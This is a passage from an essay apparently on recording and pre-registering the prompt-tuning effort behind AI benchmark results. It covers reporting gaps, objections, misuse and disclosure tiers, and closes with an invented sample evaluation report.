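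Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined public records of 101,843 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each record had the minimum needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this was only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it also included the scaffold and the evaluation's plan and limits. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these.

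In the records that Reuel and colleagues collected, 180 pairs of model and benchmark had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. The exact zero is a little suspicious, because the collection was built from structured records and leaderboards, which may have left out a temperature that a developer gave in a footnote. A missing temperature also doesn't matter for a model that ignores the setting. Still, a reader with only the public record usually can't work out why two scores differ, and among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than the study's threshold of 5%.

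The share of benchmarks with a link to a pre-registered plan was also 0.0%. This may reflect the database more than evaluators' practices, because the field is part of the new format and few people have had a chance to fill it in. Some evaluators do pre-register their work. Hu and Tang did so for one of their studies of prompt tuning, and Starace registered hypotheses before comparing scaffolds.

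Reporting only the best five of twenty benchmarks overstates a model's ability in much the same way as reporting only the best of twenty prompts. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, examined system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) from late 2025, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The cards contained very little information about why developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had tested the model on others and left out the results.

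More recent launch results can clearly report the effort a model spends during a run, as ARC Prize's scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra did, but this is different from the effort someone spent finding the setup.

### Costs and objections

Keeping these records takes work, but a program can do much of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi patched two open-source agents, with about 30 lines of code each, to save a record of the settings and costs after every run. A program can't record why somebody abandoned a prompt, so the evaluator has to add that by hand, along with the hours spent. One line per prompt would be enough for most purposes.

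A report needn't repeat every detail for every test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, accepts general statements about a whole suite of evaluations for some of its criteria. A company that tunes all its chemistry tests in the same way could describe the method once. Reuel and colleagues warn that evaluators have made little use of long forms, and they treat a half-completed record as better than none. That seems right for elicitation effort too. Evaluators can write down the number of settings tried and the size of the tuning set in a minute, and readers can learn a good deal from those two figures.

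Companies may also want to keep their prompts and scaffolds secret. This is a reason to withhold a prompt's text, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of prompts they tried. A company can also publish a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but it lets an auditor who is shown the prompt later check that it's the same one. Costs are more sensitive, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that some researchers omit them because they make a result look expensive.

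The risk of misuse is more serious. If an evaluator had to get around a model's safeguards, a complete record of the search would show others how to do the same. Novices could also copy a published prompt for a dangerous task. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Under this approach, the public might learn how the evaluators designed the test and what they concluded, while the developer gets the prompts that worked. Even the number of hours spent can be sensitive, because an attacker who reads that two people got past the safeguards in an afternoon may decide it's worth trying.

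The Canadian guidance also recommends keeping a large part of the test items private, since developers may train later models on anything public. An evaluator can still report how many items they used for tuning and how they chose them.

Evaluators report their own hours and may be tempted to misstate them. A company trying to prove that its model can't do something dangerous gains by exaggerating its effort, while one that wants to impress customers gains by understating the effort behind a high score. Time-stamped logs are harder to fake than a total reported at the end. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge whether the hours are more likely to be overstated or understated.

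### Pre-registering the search

An evaluator who documents the elicitation effort only afterwards can leave things out. Pre-registration makes this harder. Before collecting data, the evaluator puts a plan in a repository that records the date, and readers can later compare the plan with what the evaluator did. The Network calls this best practice, and AISI already does it, partly to speed up its work, according to Carro and colleagues.

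*PREP-Eval* is Carro and colleagues' protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations of all kinds. It has six phases, and evaluators register their plan after the first three, which cover the goals, the design and the project plan. After collecting and analysing the data, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. If the subject is sensitive, the plan can stay private or be shared only with trusted reviewers.

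The main argument for registering plans in advance is that developers who test their own models have an incentive to choose the benchmarks, comparisons and metrics that make the models look best, much as drug companies once hid trials that had gone badly. Most countries now require drug companies to register their methods and analysis plans before a trial. An evaluator could run the tests first and register the plan afterwards, but Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan.

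They also answer the common objections that pre-registration takes work and rules out exploration. The work comes at the start, when problems such as having too few items for the planned analysis are still easy to fix. Evaluators may also depart from the plan to explore, as long as they say so. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a pre-registered audit of academic AI evaluations, has a section that lists its deviations.

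Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol can do more harm than good when time is very short, when the work is purely exploratory, or when a test is already routine. The first two often apply to elicitation. Outside evaluators may have little time with a new model, and nobody can register the best prompt before reading any transcripts.

An evaluator can register the rules of the search: which items are for tuning, how much time and money to spend, when to stop, how to pick the winning prompt, and how many times to run it on the evaluation set. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a similar difficulty in statistics, where fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. It therefore proposes registering in two parts, starting with questions that researchers answer before they train anything. An evaluator could likewise register the rules at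 the start and the final prompt just before opening the evaluation set. The second step takes a few minutes and stops anyone from quietly changing the prompt after a disappointing result.

The evidence for this comes mostly from other sciences. Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to five published studies and one hypothetical case, which shows that evaluators could use it but not that their results would be more accurate. Their case for using it is strongest in audits and high-stakes decisions, where outsiders have to trust the result. For a routine comparison of two models, a separate evaluation set and an honest count of the settings tried probably give most of the benefit.

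### A sample report

The report below is invented, including the model, the benchmark and every number. The second half of the search added one point, equal to one tuning task, so more prompts of the same kind would probably have changed little. The score on the evaluation set is four points lower than the best tuning score, a gap that luck in choosing among 24 settings could explain.

| Invented example | Model X on repairing spreadsheets |
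|---|---|
| Question | How well could a company with its own engineers get Model X to repair spreadsheets? |
| Final settings | Version of 3 November 2026, developer's interface, prompt 14 (in the appendix), temperature 1.0, high effort, 200,000 tokens per task, one attempt |
| Data | 5 exploratory, 100 tuning and 300 evaluation tasks, with no overlap |
| Search | 24 settings; one engineer wrote each new prompt after reading failed transcripts; the appendix lists the 23 discarded settings with scores and reasons |
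| Effort | 18 person-hours; 144 million tokens ($288) for the search and 36 million ($72) for the final runs |
| Best tuning score so far | 48% after 1 setting, 61% after 6, 66% after 12, 67% after 24 |
| Result on the evaluation set | 63% (95% interval 57.5% to 68.5%); the starting prompt scored 47% |
| Remaining failures | 70 wrong formulas, 29 runs out of tokens, 12 edits to the wrong sheet |
| Room for improvement | A larger token budget might rescue some of the 29 unfinished runs; the evaluators know of no other easy way to raise the score dramatically |
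| Interests and omissions | The developer paid for the evaluation; the evaluation tasks remain private |
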